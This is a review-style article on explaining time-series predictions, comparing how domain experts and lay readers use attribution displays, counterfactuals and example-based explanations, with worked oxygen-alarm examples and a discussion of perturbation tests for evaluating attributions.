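# Who can use explanations of time-series predictions: domain experts and non-experts compared

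## Attribution displays for time-series predictions and the people who read them

A time series is a record of one or more quantities over time, such as a patient's blood oxygen during an operation, the temperature in an industrial reactor or a city's electricity demand. Machine-learning models find regularities in past series and use them to make predictions. The more accurate models perform too many calculations for anyone to follow, so developers often attach an explanation to each prediction. The most common kind is an attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to the prediction. An attribution display shows these scores as a picture, such as a bar chart or a coloured heatmap over a line plot. Its readers may be anaesthetists, plant operators, engineers, patients or members of the public, whose knowledge differs widely.

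### Predicting from data over time

A time series is univariate if it records one quantity and multivariate if it records several. Forecasting means predicting later values from earlier ones. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (Saluja, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model receives lagged values, those from one or more steps back, and returns the value at the next step or at several later ones. Classification assigns a whole stretch of data to a category. Anomaly detection flags stretches that depart from normal behaviour. These tasks overlap in practice. A forecast becomes an alarm once someone sets a limit on it, and many anomaly detectors are classifiers with two categories, "normal" and "anomalous".

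In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) describe Prescience, a system that estimates, during an operation, the patient's risk of hypoxaemia within the next five minutes. They define hypoxaemia as a fall in blood oxygen saturation to 92% or lower, and they trained and tested the system on the records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. An anaesthetist can't tell the reason for the risk from a figure such as "2.4 times the usual odds" alone, so the screen also lists the factors behind it, showing those that raise the risk in purple and those that lower it in green.

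Paper pulp mills cook wood in a large vessel, the digester, to remove lignin, the substance that binds the fibres. The Kappa value indicates how much lignin remains, and the usual target is 30, with some tolerance. Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, built a prototype that forecasts this value and explains the forecast. The operators who receive the explanation already have their own way of reading the data. When the process drifts, they plot the related variables together and look back over as much as eight hours for an obvious cause. If they find none, they search weeks, months or even a year of history for a similar episode and see what worked then.

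### From a prediction to a set of scores

An attribution method takes a model, one input and the resulting prediction, and returns a score for each component of the input. In a time series, each measurement of a variable is a separate component, so a variable measured ten times gets ten scores. Na Pattalung, Ingviya and Chaichulee (2021), in *Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality*, predicted deaths in intensive care from 48 hours of data, consisting of 7 vital signs in hourly steps and 16 laboratory values in eight-hour steps. Attribution for a single patient therefore produces 432 scores.

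Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in each input. Surrogate methods such as LIME run the model on many altered copies of the input and fit a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model's coefficients can then serve as attribution scores. Attribution still dominates research on explaining time-series models, according to *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), and the leading methods now work by masking or altering segments of the data.

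In additive attribution, the scores must sum to the prediction minus a baseline, which is the model's output for some reference input. Lundberg and Lee introduced the best-known method of this kind, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Wang, Song and Wang found in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (2026) that SHAP has become the dominant explanation method in prediction models for anaesthesia, although most of those models are not yet in clinical use.

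An invented model with three inputs is enough to show the arithmetic. It computes a risk score from blood-oxygen readings ten minutes ago, five minutes ago and now:

score = 78.6 − 0.1 × (ten minutes ago) − 0.2 × (five minutes ago) − 0.5 × (now)

The weights are negative because lower oxygen means higher risk, and the latest reading's weight is the largest in magnitude. If every reading is at the baseline of 97%, the score is 1.0. A patient with readings of 97, 95 and 92 has a score of 3.9, so the attribution divides the 2.9-point difference among the three readings. For a linear model with independent inputs, each input's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the reading and its average, which here is the baseline.

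| Reading | Value | Baseline | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes ago | 97 | 97 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Five minutes ago | 95 | 97 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Now | 92 | 97 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum | | | | 2.9 |

The zero in the first row is easy to misread, because the model does use that reading. Its contribution is zero only because 97 equals the baseline. A simple gradient method would give the same reading a score of −0.1, its weight, whatever its value. With a baseline of 95, the contributions become −0.2, 0 and 1.5. The middle reading now contributes nothing and the oldest one appears to protect the patient, though neither the patient nor the model has changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, frame the choice of baseline as the question "Compared to what?" They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and want researchers to report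 those assumptions along with the heatmap.

Few models in real use are linear, and in the others the effect of one reading can depend on another. Suppose the score gained one extra point whenever the last two readings were both below 96. If one starts from the baseline and switches in the patient's actual readings one at a time, the extra point appears only when the second low reading arrives, so the credit depends on the order. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives half a point to each. For *n* inputs the general formula is

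$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

where *N* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out input *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive scores satisfy three conditions together: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing input scores zero, and an input whose effect grows when the model changes never receives a lower score.

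The proof does not specify how to compute *v*, and the choice matters a good deal for time series. One option is to replace the unknown inputs with reference values. Another is to estimate their probable values from the known inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the inputs are independent. Successive oxygen readings are not independent. Replacing single readings in a minute-by-minute record can produce a jagged trace that no patient would have, and the model's response to such a trace is a poor guide to its response to real ones. Computer tests of these methods check for this weakness, among others.

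Prescience applies the additive rule in a clinical display. In one published example, a normal pulse multiplies the odds of hypoxaemia by 0.75, a low tidal volume (the amount of gas the patient exhales per breath) by 1.4, a high body mass index by 1.9 and all other factors together by 1.2. Combined, they multiply the odds by 2.4. The factors multiply because the display uses odds, but their logarithms add: −0.29 + 0.34 + 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.87, the logarithm of 2.4.

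Whether changing a ventilator setting would help a patient is a medical question that cannot be settled from attribution scores alone. The scores do not show, for example, that raising the tidal volume would remove its share of the risk. Lundberg and colleagues encourage a reading close to this when they write that some factors are modifiable and that the explanation helps the anaesthetist plan an intervention. Na Pattalung and colleagues go further and describe SHAP as giving a "causal explanation" of the network's decision, which is defensible, at most, as a statement about the network's calculation. Sarpong and Commey caution that most attribution methods measure associations, which support causal claims only under assumptions that researchers seldom state and data seldom meet.

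### Ways to draw the same scores

The contributions 0, 0.4 and 2.5 are the same attribution however they are drawn, but different drawings require different things of the reader. *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* (Schlegel and Keim, 2021) reviewed the designs then in use.

The most direct design colours the data by attribution score. The oxygen trace would be pale at 97, lightly tinted at 95 and deep red at 92, so the reader finds value and score in the same place. Some versions mark each measurement with a coloured circle. On a long recording, later circles hide earlier ones, a fault known as overplotting. A continuous coloured line avoids most of this, but a white-to-red scale makes the low-scoring parts of the data almost invisible.

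A background heatmap colours a vertical strip behind each time step and leaves the line unchanged. In the oxygen example, the third strip would be dark and the first blank. In real examples, high scores often stand directly beside low ones, and the background breaks up into stripes. Schlegel and Keim found that both experts and non-experts struggle to understand this, because people expect a model to respond to a pattern over time, such as the shape of a heartbeat, and not to isolated samples. Better colours will not fix this, since the problem is in the scores. The drawing itself can also cause difficulty, because non-experts need more time to understand it when the heatmap is large and the line is small. In 2020, Mujkanovic and colleagues tried a compromise, surrounding the line with a coloured pipe that widens where the scores are high.

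Designers often use a grid to show many variables, with one row per variable and one column per time step. The oxygen scores would fill three cells of one row, with heart rate and blood pressure below. Na Pattalung and colleagues coloured contributions red where they raised the predicted risk of death and blue where they lowered it. For one patient with a predicted probability of 0.86, their explanation highlighted a faster heart rate with falling oxygen and blood pressure four hours before death, and a rise in glucose sixteen hours before. A grid is compact, but some versions omit the measurements, so readers can see from a red cell that a reading mattered but not whether it was high or low. Assaf and Schumann used such a grid for energy consumption in 2019, and Schlegel and Keim judged some of its patterns hard to explain even with domain knowledge. *Interactive dense pixel visualizations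 for time series and model attribution explanations* (2024) extends the grid to raw measurements and whole datasets, which are too large for line plots.

Bar charts make scores easy to compare but drop the time axis. If three oxygen readings have scores of 0, 0.4 and 2.5, separate bars show their relative sizes, and the same bars laid end to end show the total. With many inputs, the usual practice is to add up each variable's scores over time. The three oxygen readings would then merge into one bar of 2.9, and the reader could no longer tell that the latest reading supplied most of it. Positive and negative scores from different moments can also cancel out. Prescience addresses this with a second view, which turns the bar on its side and repeats it for every time point, so that each factor becomes a band that widens or narrows during the operation. In the published case, this view shows a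 drop in tidal volume driving the sudden rise in risk.

Forecasts that cover several future time steps are more complicated to explain, because each predicted value has its own set of scores. *PAX-TS* (2025) therefore starts from the user's question. "Why is the forecast of productivity at 15:00 so low?" calls for a plot of how much each past time step influenced that value, while a question about the overall trend calls for a coarser summary.

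### Alternatives to attribution, and a way to test understanding

Schlegel and Keim were dissatisfied with these pictures, so they favour counterfactuals for non-experts and reserve attributions for domain experts. A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed input that would have led the model to a different prediction. If the oxygen model sounded an alarm at a score of 3, the patient above would set it off with a score of 3.9. If the latest reading had been 94 instead of 92, the score would have been 2.9 and the alarm would not have sounded. To prevent the alarm by changing only the reading from five minutes ago, that reading would have to be above 99.5. This is a much larger change, so a search for the smallest change to a single reading selects the latest one.

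Most methods frame this search as a trade-off between how firmly the altered series produces the desired prediction and how far it lies from the original, as Schlegel and Seidl explain in *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026). Time makes the task harder because a change at one moment usually implies changes at the moments around it. A cardiologist would not be persuaded by a counterfactual heart trace with an abrupt artificial peak. The search can also find a change that exploits a quirk of the model near its decision boundary and has no real-world meaning. A numerical forecast has no category to switch, so the designer must first define what counts as a different outcome. For the pulp digester, Zhang and colleagues chose a Kappa value between 27 and 32.

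Explanation by example shows past cases that the model treats as similar to the present one. The pulp prototype combines this with counterfactual explanation. It retrieves the five closest historical episodes that ended inside the desired range and shows them, labelled as history, instead of an artificially altered series. This search resembles what operators do on their own. However, the closest real episode may differ from the present one in many respects at once, and operators who tried the prototype had trouble judging how similar the two were.

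Researchers can test whether an explanation has taught its reader anything about the model through forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output from the explanation. This suits classifiers, where the reader picks one category from a few. In 2021, Saluja and colleagues rejected it for their sales forecasts because, they argued, a forecast can take infinitely many values. They planned instead to ask people whether they agreed with an output they could see. Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, adapted forward simulation to forecasts. They covered the forecast on the screen with a sheet of paper and asked control-room operators in mining and pulp production to point to where the hidden line would go and say by how many units it would rise or fall.

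The operators could guess the model's hidden forecasts, but mostly without using the explanations. Of the 13 in the published count, only 4 relied on them. The others checked the sensors they watch every day and predicted where the process was heading, as they do in their ordinary work. A good guess may therefore reflect knowledge of pulp or ore rather than any understanding of the model. Brorsson and colleagues advise including both correct and incorrect forecasts among the hidden ones, so that an operator who predicts the process correctly won't always match the model.

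### Three kinds of knowledge

That result reflects a difference between knowing the process and knowing the model, which the word "expert" tends to blur. A domain expert, such as an anaesthetist or a plant operator, has training in the field the data come from, while a non-expert, or lay reader, lacks that training. Machine-learning knowledge, an understanding of how models and explanation methods work, is a separate matter. Most of the pulp mill operators whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed had no idea how a model arrives at its output, although they knew how to run the mill. A data scientist may understand the model but not the process that produced the data.

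Knowledge of the particular patient or machine is a third kind, and all three matter for reading the oxygen display. A reader with domain knowledge knows that 92% is low and that a fall of five points in ten minutes is worrying. A reader with machine-learning knowledge understands that the first reading's zero is relative to a baseline and that the 2.5 does not measure the benefit of any treatment. Someone who has been in the room may know that the sensor slipped when the patient was turned, or that this patient has a chronic lung disease and is usually at 92%. If 92% is usual for the patient, the whole attribution rests on the wrong comparison, and understanding the algorithm better would not reveal this.

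The division draws on a finer scheme in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021). The scheme separates formal knowledge, learned from textbooks, from instrumental knowledge, gained by using tools, and personal knowledge, gained from experience. Each can concern machine learning, the data domain or the wider setting, which they call the milieu. Familiarity with one patient or one digester is a narrow part of personal knowledge of the data domain. It is a separate category here because monitoring always concerns an individual case, and because the person who knows that case may have no professional standing.

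Suresh and colleagues object to earlier schemes that ranked users on a single scale from novice to expert. Several of those scales measured only machine-learning skill, so a senior physician would rank near the bottom, next to the patient. Labels based on role also group doctors with patients, since both are "consumers" of a model's output, even though they need different things from it. Knowledge from one area can also carry over to another. Clinicians with no training in machine learning can apply habits learned from other medical instruments, such as expecting a device to be wrong sometimes.

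Two studies that compare "experts" with "non-experts" may be comparing quite different people. One may compare programmers with students and another nurses with the general public, so a difference between the groups in the first study is weak evidence of a difference in the second. Lay readers can also have knowledge that both programmers and nurses lack. A person with diabetes who wears a glucose sensor may not know endocrinology or neural networks, but may be the only one who knows that the dip at three o'clock followed a missed lunch.

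## The argument that experts and non-experts need different explanations

Schlegel and Keim made the clearest case for giving the two groups different explanations in their 2021 review. They recommended counterfactuals for non-experts and attributions for domain experts. They argued from published designs and other researchers' findings, and ran no experiment of their own.

### From hard-to-read heatmaps to two audiences

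Attribution heatmaps came to time series from image recognition. They work well on photographs because viewers already recognise what is highlighted, such as a wheel or a dog's ear. Few people recognise anything in a section of a line plot, so they can see which section is highlighted but not what it shows, and even experts often struggle with this.

They draw on two earlier works for a replacement. In a 2020 study by Jeyakumar and colleagues, people preferred explanation by example to heatmaps. Schlegel and Keim also cite a 2019 paper by the psychologist Ruth Byrne for the idea that people decide and explain by contrast. Someone asked why a train was late, for instance, tends to name whatever differed from a normal day. A counterfactual also explains by contrast, because it compares the actual series with one that would have changed the prediction.

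Jeyakumar and colleagues, though, tested real past cases rather than altered ones. Their result supports counterfactuals only if people liked having a second series to compare. If they liked that the second series was real, the result supports showing history, as the pulp mill prototype does.

Schlegel and Keim also give two versions of their recommendation. In the body of the paper, they recommend showing everyone counterfactuals first, following Ben Shneiderman's 1996 rule that visual displays should start with an overview and add detail on demand. The screen opens with the original series next to its counterfactuals. Readers can then call up the attributions, and after that change single points and see how the prediction changes. In the conclusion, they recommend counterfactuals "for non-experts and attributions only for domain experts".

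The two versions would lead to different products. With the staged design, a nurse and a patient's daughter open the same screen and each chooses how much detail to see. With a division by audience, someone must decide beforehand which of them counts as an expert, and the paper gives little help with that decision. For example, Schlegel and Keim think a display comparing several attribution methods suits experts, but reading it requires machine-learning knowledge, which a cardiologist may lack.

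### What an attribution leaves out

A strong reason to give experts and non-experts different explanations is that an attribution identifies the readings behind a prediction but leaves the reader to interpret them. The difficulty of reading heatmaps is a weaker reason, because if experts struggle with them too, a better drawing would help both groups.

In the oxygen example, the latest reading of 92% accounts for 2.5 of the 2.9 points of extra risk. An anaesthetist who sees this can ask whether the probe has slipped off the finger or the airway is blocked, and knows how to check. If the probe's pulse signal has vanished while the ventilator shows normal breaths, the probe is the more likely cause. A lay reader who sees the same 2.5 does not know to ask these questions.

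In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a formal result. They separate three things a person might understand about a prediction. For the oxygen alarm, these are whether the patient is about to become hypoxaemic, whether the model will sound the alarm, and whether the model is wrong. In their notation, *f*(*X*) is the true answer for an input *X*, *g*(*X*) is the model's answer, and an error occurs when the two differ.

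They prove that an explanation computed from the model can help a person predict the model's answer while that answer is hidden, which is what forward simulation tests, even if the person has no knowledge of the field. Once the person can see the model's answer, an explanation computed from the model alone cannot help them judge the true answer or spot an error unless they bring some knowledge of the task. For a given input, such an explanation adds no information about the true answer beyond what the model's answer already provides, so a person who knows nothing about the task can do no better than accept the model's answer.

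Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who cannot read any human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects this string of characters with the sports category. The alien still cannot tell whether the connection is right.

They call the missing ingredient intuition, a broad term that includes professional knowledge. Intuition can be about relevance (whether the model should use an input at all) or mechanism (whether the input should push the prediction in that direction). An anaesthetist uses intuition about relevance when discounting a reading taken while the probe was off the finger, and intuition about mechanism when rejecting an alarm set off by a *rising* oxygen level. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), a follow-up, treats domain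 expertise as only one source of intuition, alongside experience and pattern recognition. A relative who knows that a patient's oxygen level is usually 92% may therefore have the intuition the theorem requires without any training.

The theorem assumes a reader's knowledge is fixed, but explanations can also add to it. One model for detecting fake reviews of Chicago hotels gave weight to the word "Chicago". A reader who works out why learns that people who invent a stay tend to name the city and leave out the street. Someone who wears a glucose sensor for years might learn similarly, by comparing explanations with what happened next.

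Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people recruited online, who judged from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. An invented model supplied a prediction and highlighted one of the two features. For 106 participants, the features were labelled only "feature A" and "feature B", which kept them from using most of what they knew about incomes. These participants agreed with the model in 70.64% of cases, compared with 54.32% for the 136 who saw the real labels. The researchers had designed half of the predictions to contradict common beliefs about income, and they measured agreement rather than accuracy. The experiment therefore supports only the limited conclusion that people defer to a model more when they have nothing to check it against.

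This is a good reason to expect experts to get more out of attributions, but not a reason to prefer counterfactuals for everyone else, because a counterfactual is also computed from the model alone and the same theorem applies. "If the latest reading had been 94, the alarm would not have sounded" is true whether the probe slipped or the airway closed. A lay reader who wants to know if the alarm is genuine needs information from outside the model. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how often the model is right when a particular feature is important. For the oxygen alarm, this could mean reporting what share of past alarms driven by a single low reading were genuine.

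### Counterfactuals that only an expert can reject

A lay reader also has to trust that the altered series could occur. *Physics-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Large-Scale Multivariate Time Series* (Patil, Ji and Aydin, 2026) gives an example from space weather, using a model that predicts bursts of high-energy protons from the Sun, which endanger satellites and astronauts. The model's three input channels measure the flow of protons above 10, 50 and 100 million electronvolts. Every proton above 50 or 100 is also above 10, so the 10 channel can never have a lower value than the other two. General-purpose counterfactual methods do not enforce this rule, so they can return a series that breaks it.

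Patil and colleagues added penalties to the search for a counterfactual **x**′ of the original series **x**:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \arg\min_{\mathbf{x}'} \; \|\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x}\|_1 + \lambda_1 L_{\text{valid}} + \lambda_2 P_{\text{order}} + \lambda_3 P_{\text{range}}$$

The first two terms make the usual trade-off between keeping the change small and flipping the prediction. *P*<sub>order</sub> penalises channels in the wrong order, *P*<sub>range</sub> penalises values outside the historical range, and the λs set how much each term counts. The penalties also limit how far a channel may jump between neighbouring time windows. The counterfactuals were more than 80% closer to the original series than those from DiCE, a widely used general method, on a distance measure that tolerates shifts in time. Someone who knew solar physics had to write these rules. A reader without that knowledge might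 not notice that a set of curves was impossible.

Schlegel and Seidl describe different problems with other ways of building counterfactuals. Methods that adjust one point at a time often spread changes over the whole series that are too small for the reader to see. Some methods paste in a segment from a real series of the other class, which gives realistic pieces but depends on a suitable donor and favours common patterns over rare ones. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) points out that if the donor is not aligned in time with the original, the result can be implausible even though the prediction flips. Searching in a compressed representation of the data keeps the whole series coherent but can obscure what the suggested change means. Five years after recommending counterfactuals for non-experts, Schlegel lists user-centred design and domain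 knowledge among the things the field still has to add.

Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, object that people will take a counterfactual as advice. Recommending an action requires much stronger assumptions about cause and effect than explaining why an outcome occurred. In their example of an app for people with type 2 diabetes, eating less carbohydrate at one moment also changes blood glucose later, but the usual methods alter part of the series and leave the rest as it was. They propose changing the input at one time, modelling the effect on everything that follows, and then checking whether the prediction changes.

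The oxygen alarm example shows how such advice could go badly wrong. A relative at the bedside who learns that a reading of 94 would have stopped the alarm may move the probe until the screen shows 94, which stops the alarm without helping the patient.

Chukwu and colleagues also tested four methods on three sets of heart recordings and one set of epilepsy data, with 100 series from each. A counterfactual was invalid if the model still gave its original prediction. AB-CF produced 40 invalid counterfactuals on one heart dataset and 37 on another, but none on the third. Two other methods, CoMTE and TSEvo, never produced more than 10. The valid counterfactuals were highly sensitive to random noise, which the researchers added to imitate imprecise sensors or people who follow advice imperfectly. The oxygen model has the same weakness. If the latest reading is 93.7 instead of 94, the score is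 3.05 and the alarm sounds again.

Better methods may remove some of these faults. In *GenFacts*, Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model to produce more plausible counterfactuals, which received the highest interpretability scores in a study with people. They tested it on radar recordings of gestures and on the pen movements of handwritten letters. Almost every reader knows handwriting well enough to see when a letter is malformed, but few could do the same for a heart trace. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) presents a method that keeps the altered series close in shape to real examples of the target class. This spares lay readers some of the work of judging plausibility, but they still cannot tell from a realistic series whether the probe has slipped.

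### Experts who find what they expect

The argument for giving attributions to experts depends on their using their knowledge to correct the model. But that knowledge may also lead them to approve a prediction too readily. Chen and colleagues found signs of this among 70 participants who believed, as the researchers had assumed, that income rises with education and age, and that education matters more. When predictions fitted these beliefs, participants agreed with the model 90.71% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 83.57% if it highlighted age, although the predictions were the same.

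That is reasonable if the belief is correct, and it is how knowledge helps people catch errors. It becomes a problem when the explanation is too vague to contradict a mistaken belief. Suppose the oxygen display colours the last two minutes of a trace red. An anaesthetist who already suspects a blocked airway will probably take the red patch to mean that the model has detected one. The same patch would appear if the model were responding to electrical noise from a surgical instrument. The participants in the income study were members of the public, so the claim that anaesthetists behave this way is an inference. If they do, experts need explanations precise enough to prove them wrong, and heatmaps over time often lack that precision.

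### Changing the units instead of the audience

Some researchers argue that a score for each time point is hard to interpret because a single time point seldom means anything to experts or non-experts. They would keep attribution but assign the scores to larger or more meaningful parts of the data.

*InteDisUX* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) merges points into segments. It starts with many short segments of equal length and adds up the scores in each. It then joins neighbouring segments step by step, as long as the joined segments stand out more clearly from those around them and the explanation matches the model at least as well as before. The reader sees a few segments instead of hundreds of points, but the segments have no names, so the reader still has to work out what each one represents.

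Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, go further and let the user choose the units. They explain that heatmaps suit images better than signals because a nearer object in a photograph hides the one behind it, so each pixel usually belongs to one object, whereas the sources in a signal add together. For example, a wrist sensor that measures the pulse with light also picks up arm movement. Every reading mixes the two, so colouring a reading red doesn't show which of them the model used.

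Their method, Cross-domain Integrated Gradients, extends an older gradient method called Integrated Gradients. The older method moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and measures the model's sensitivity to each reading along the way. A reading's score is its average sensitivity multiplied by its distance from the baseline, and the scores sum to the change in the prediction. Kechris and colleagues first apply a transformation *T* that converts the series *x* into other quantities *z*, such as frequencies. The transformation must be reversible, so that *T*<sup>−1</sup> turns *z* back into the series that the model *f* expects. For real-valued quantities, the score of each one is

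$$\text{score}_i = (z_i - \hat z_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial (f \circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_i}\,dt$$

where *ẑ* is the transformed baseline and *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The model itself does not change. Frequencies involve complex numbers, and the paper's main mathematical contribution is a version of the formula that handles them and still adds up correctly.

The oxygen model shows what a change of units can do. The readings 97, 95 and 92 contain the same information as a starting level of 97, a change of −2 and a change of −3. Rewriting the model in these quantities gives new weights and new contributions:

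| Quantity | Value | Baseline | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 97 | 97 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Change over the first five minutes | −2 | 0 | −0.7 | 1.4 |
| Change over the last five minutes | −3 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | | | | 2.9 |

Scoring each reading attributes most of the prediction to the latest value, whereas scoring the changes between readings attributes it almost equally to the two falls. Both attributions are correct, but only the second suggests a steady decline.

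Kechris and colleagues applied the method to a model that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. A clean pulse signal consists mainly of the heart's own frequency and twice that frequency. In a recording where the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, the method gave those two frequencies the highest scores. In another, where the error was almost 27 beats per minute, it gave the highest scores to frequencies unrelated to the heart. An expert who expected to see a heartbeat could not easily explain away that second result. Deleting the highest-scoring 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the highest-scoring 3% of time points and 9 for frequencies chosen at random.

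For epileptic seizures, they used a transformation that separates the mixed signals from scalp electrodes into independent sources. In the published example, the model's prediction depended mostly on the source with the most seizure activity, and the sources with muscle noise received no weight. For forecasts, they split an artificial series into trend and season. In a long-range forecast by TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, most of the error came from underestimating the trend. A manager with no training in statistics could probably follow that explanation.

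Someone still has to pick the right transformation. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice produces clean-looking maps that may mislead, and that interpreting the scores requires domain expertise. A reader who sees a high score at 1.2 hertz needs to know that this corresponds to 72 beats per minute, and that this is a normal resting pulse for an adult.

Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) developed GRAIL, a method for scoring regions that already have names. Cardiologists, for example, divide a heartbeat into the P wave (the upper chambers activating), the QRS complex (a sharp spike from the lower chambers) and the T wave (the lower chambers recovering). Scoring a region requires the model's output without that region, but no real heartbeat lacks a QRS complex. Earlier methods replace the region with an unrealistic flat line or average. GRAIL describes each region by a few features,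 such as its level, trend and peak, and generates a realistic replacement with features drawn from a reference group. By default that group is normal heartbeats, so the score reflects how much the region's departure from normal changed the prediction.

The scores are Owen values, which adapt the Shapley averaging used in SHAP to inputs that come in groups. For example, the scores for the height and width of the QRS complex add up to the score for the whole complex. The method can also score facts about the patient on the same scale. In a test on 40 recordings, with a model that detects thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, age had a larger average effect than any part of the heartbeat and ranked first in 62.5% of cases. Anyone can understand that result and ask whether a model for reading heart traces should depend so much on age, but answering requires knowledge of cardiology,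 because the normal limits for a heart trace shift with age.

GRAIL's regions also improve correctness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what drove the prediction, but the improvement depends on the test. Menadjiev and colleagues removed regions and checked whether the model's response followed the ranking of the scores. With realistic replacements, GRAIL reached a correlation of 0.83 on heartbeats, while the best older method reached 0.66. With simple fillers, GRAIL fell to 0.37 and several older methods did better. With realistic replacements but automatically detected regions instead of cardiologists' markings, GRAIL's score dropped from 0.83 to 0.50. Much of its advantage on heartbeats therefore comes from domain knowledge supplied by experts in advance. The full calculation also takes about 18 seconds per heartbeat, which is too slow for a live monitor, and the much faster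 approximation is less accurate.

Changing the units of an explanation thus shifts some of the interpretive work from the reader to the designer, who still has to know the audience. Cardiologists understand "QRS complex", but most patients don't and might need "the main beat" instead. Menadjiev and colleagues consider GRAIL's usefulness to domain experts the most important open question about it, and plan to run a user study next.

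## Computer tests of whether attributions point to the right data

A display that highlights the wrong readings can mislead any reader, and most readers have no way of noticing. Researchers don't know the true reasons for a neural network's prediction, so they can't check the attribution scores against them. They use two main kinds of computer test, neither of which involves human readers. In a perturbation test, they alter the highest-scoring readings and see whether the prediction changes. In a localisation test, they plant a known signal in artificial data and check whether the readings that contain it score highly.

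### Altering the readings with the highest scores

A perturbation test assumes that a prediction will change if someone destroys the readings it depends on. The researcher ranks the readings by attribution score, replaces the top one, runs the model again, replaces the next, and so on. If the model's confidence falls quickly, the ranking was probably good.

Some models lose confidence after any tampering, so the test needs a comparison. A common measure, the degradation score, gets one by making the replacements twice, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up:

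$$DS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(p_i^{\text{lowest first}} - p_i^{\text{highest first}}\right)$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction after *i* replacements, and *m* is the number of replacements. Suppose a model initially gives an alarm a probability of 0.90. Replacing the two highest-scoring readings one after the other lowers this to 0.40 and then 0.20, while replacing the two lowest-scoring ones lowers it to 0.85 and then 0.80. The degradation score is the average of the differences at each step, 0.45 and 0.60, which is 0.525. A score near zero means the ranking was no better than an arbitrary order, and a negative score means it was reversed.

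*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues, 2019) was the first study to run perturbation tests on time series. The researchers tried five attribution methods on ten datasets and three kinds of neural network. As a control, they also altered the same number of randomly chosen readings. On a simple convolutional network, which scans the series with small filters, accuracy fell by 0.29 on their normalised scale when they averaged out the stretches that SHAP scored highest, compared with 0.10 for random stretches.

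SHAP performed well on all three networks, but the performance of other methods depended heavily on the model. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with a reference state, did well on the convolutional network. On a recurrent network, which reads the series one step at a time, altering the readings DeepLIFT ranked highest had no effect. LIME did worst. On the most advanced networks, altering the readings it ranked highest did less damage than altering random ones.

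### No neutral value for a missing reading

These tests require the researcher to "remove" a reading, but the model's input must still have a number in that position. The invented oxygen model shows how much the choice of number affects the test result. The patient's readings of 97, 95 and 92 gave a risk score of 3.9, and the latest reading contributed most of the extra risk.

| Replacement for the latest reading | Value | New risk score |
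|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 49.9 |
| Highest reading minus this one | 5 | 47.4 |
| Average of the three readings | 94.7 | 2.6 |
| Baseline | 97 | 1.4 |

The model processes a zero as a reading of no oxygen in the blood, so "removing" the alarming reading by setting it to zero raises the predicted risk much further. Setting the oldest reading to zero also raises the risk, by 9.7 points, although that reading's attribution was zero. Many researchers first rescale the data so that the average becomes zero, which makes zero an ordinary value. But an ordinary value is still information, and the model may process a stretch of identical averages as it would readings from a stable patient or a disconnected probe.

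In 2019, Schlegel and colleagues tested replacing readings with the highest value minus the reading. The convolutional network's accuracy fell by 0.46 when SHAP chose the readings and by 0.45 when they were chosen at random. The replacement did so much damage that the test could barely distinguish SHAP from chance. *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020) repeated the concern that zeros can bias the data and even help a model classify it, and extended the tests to seven ways of altering points and intervals. But *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (2023) concluded from three datasets that perturbation can evaluate attributions effectively.

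Later work gives less reason for confidence. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, judged the same attributions with six different replacements. One attribution method, feature occlusion, hides parts of the series and measures how the output changes. On a dataset called Wafer, its attributions for one network scored 0.329 when the replacement was a local average and −0.164 when it was random noise. Depending on the replacement, a researcher who tried only one could have concluded that the method was fairly good or that its rankings were backwards.

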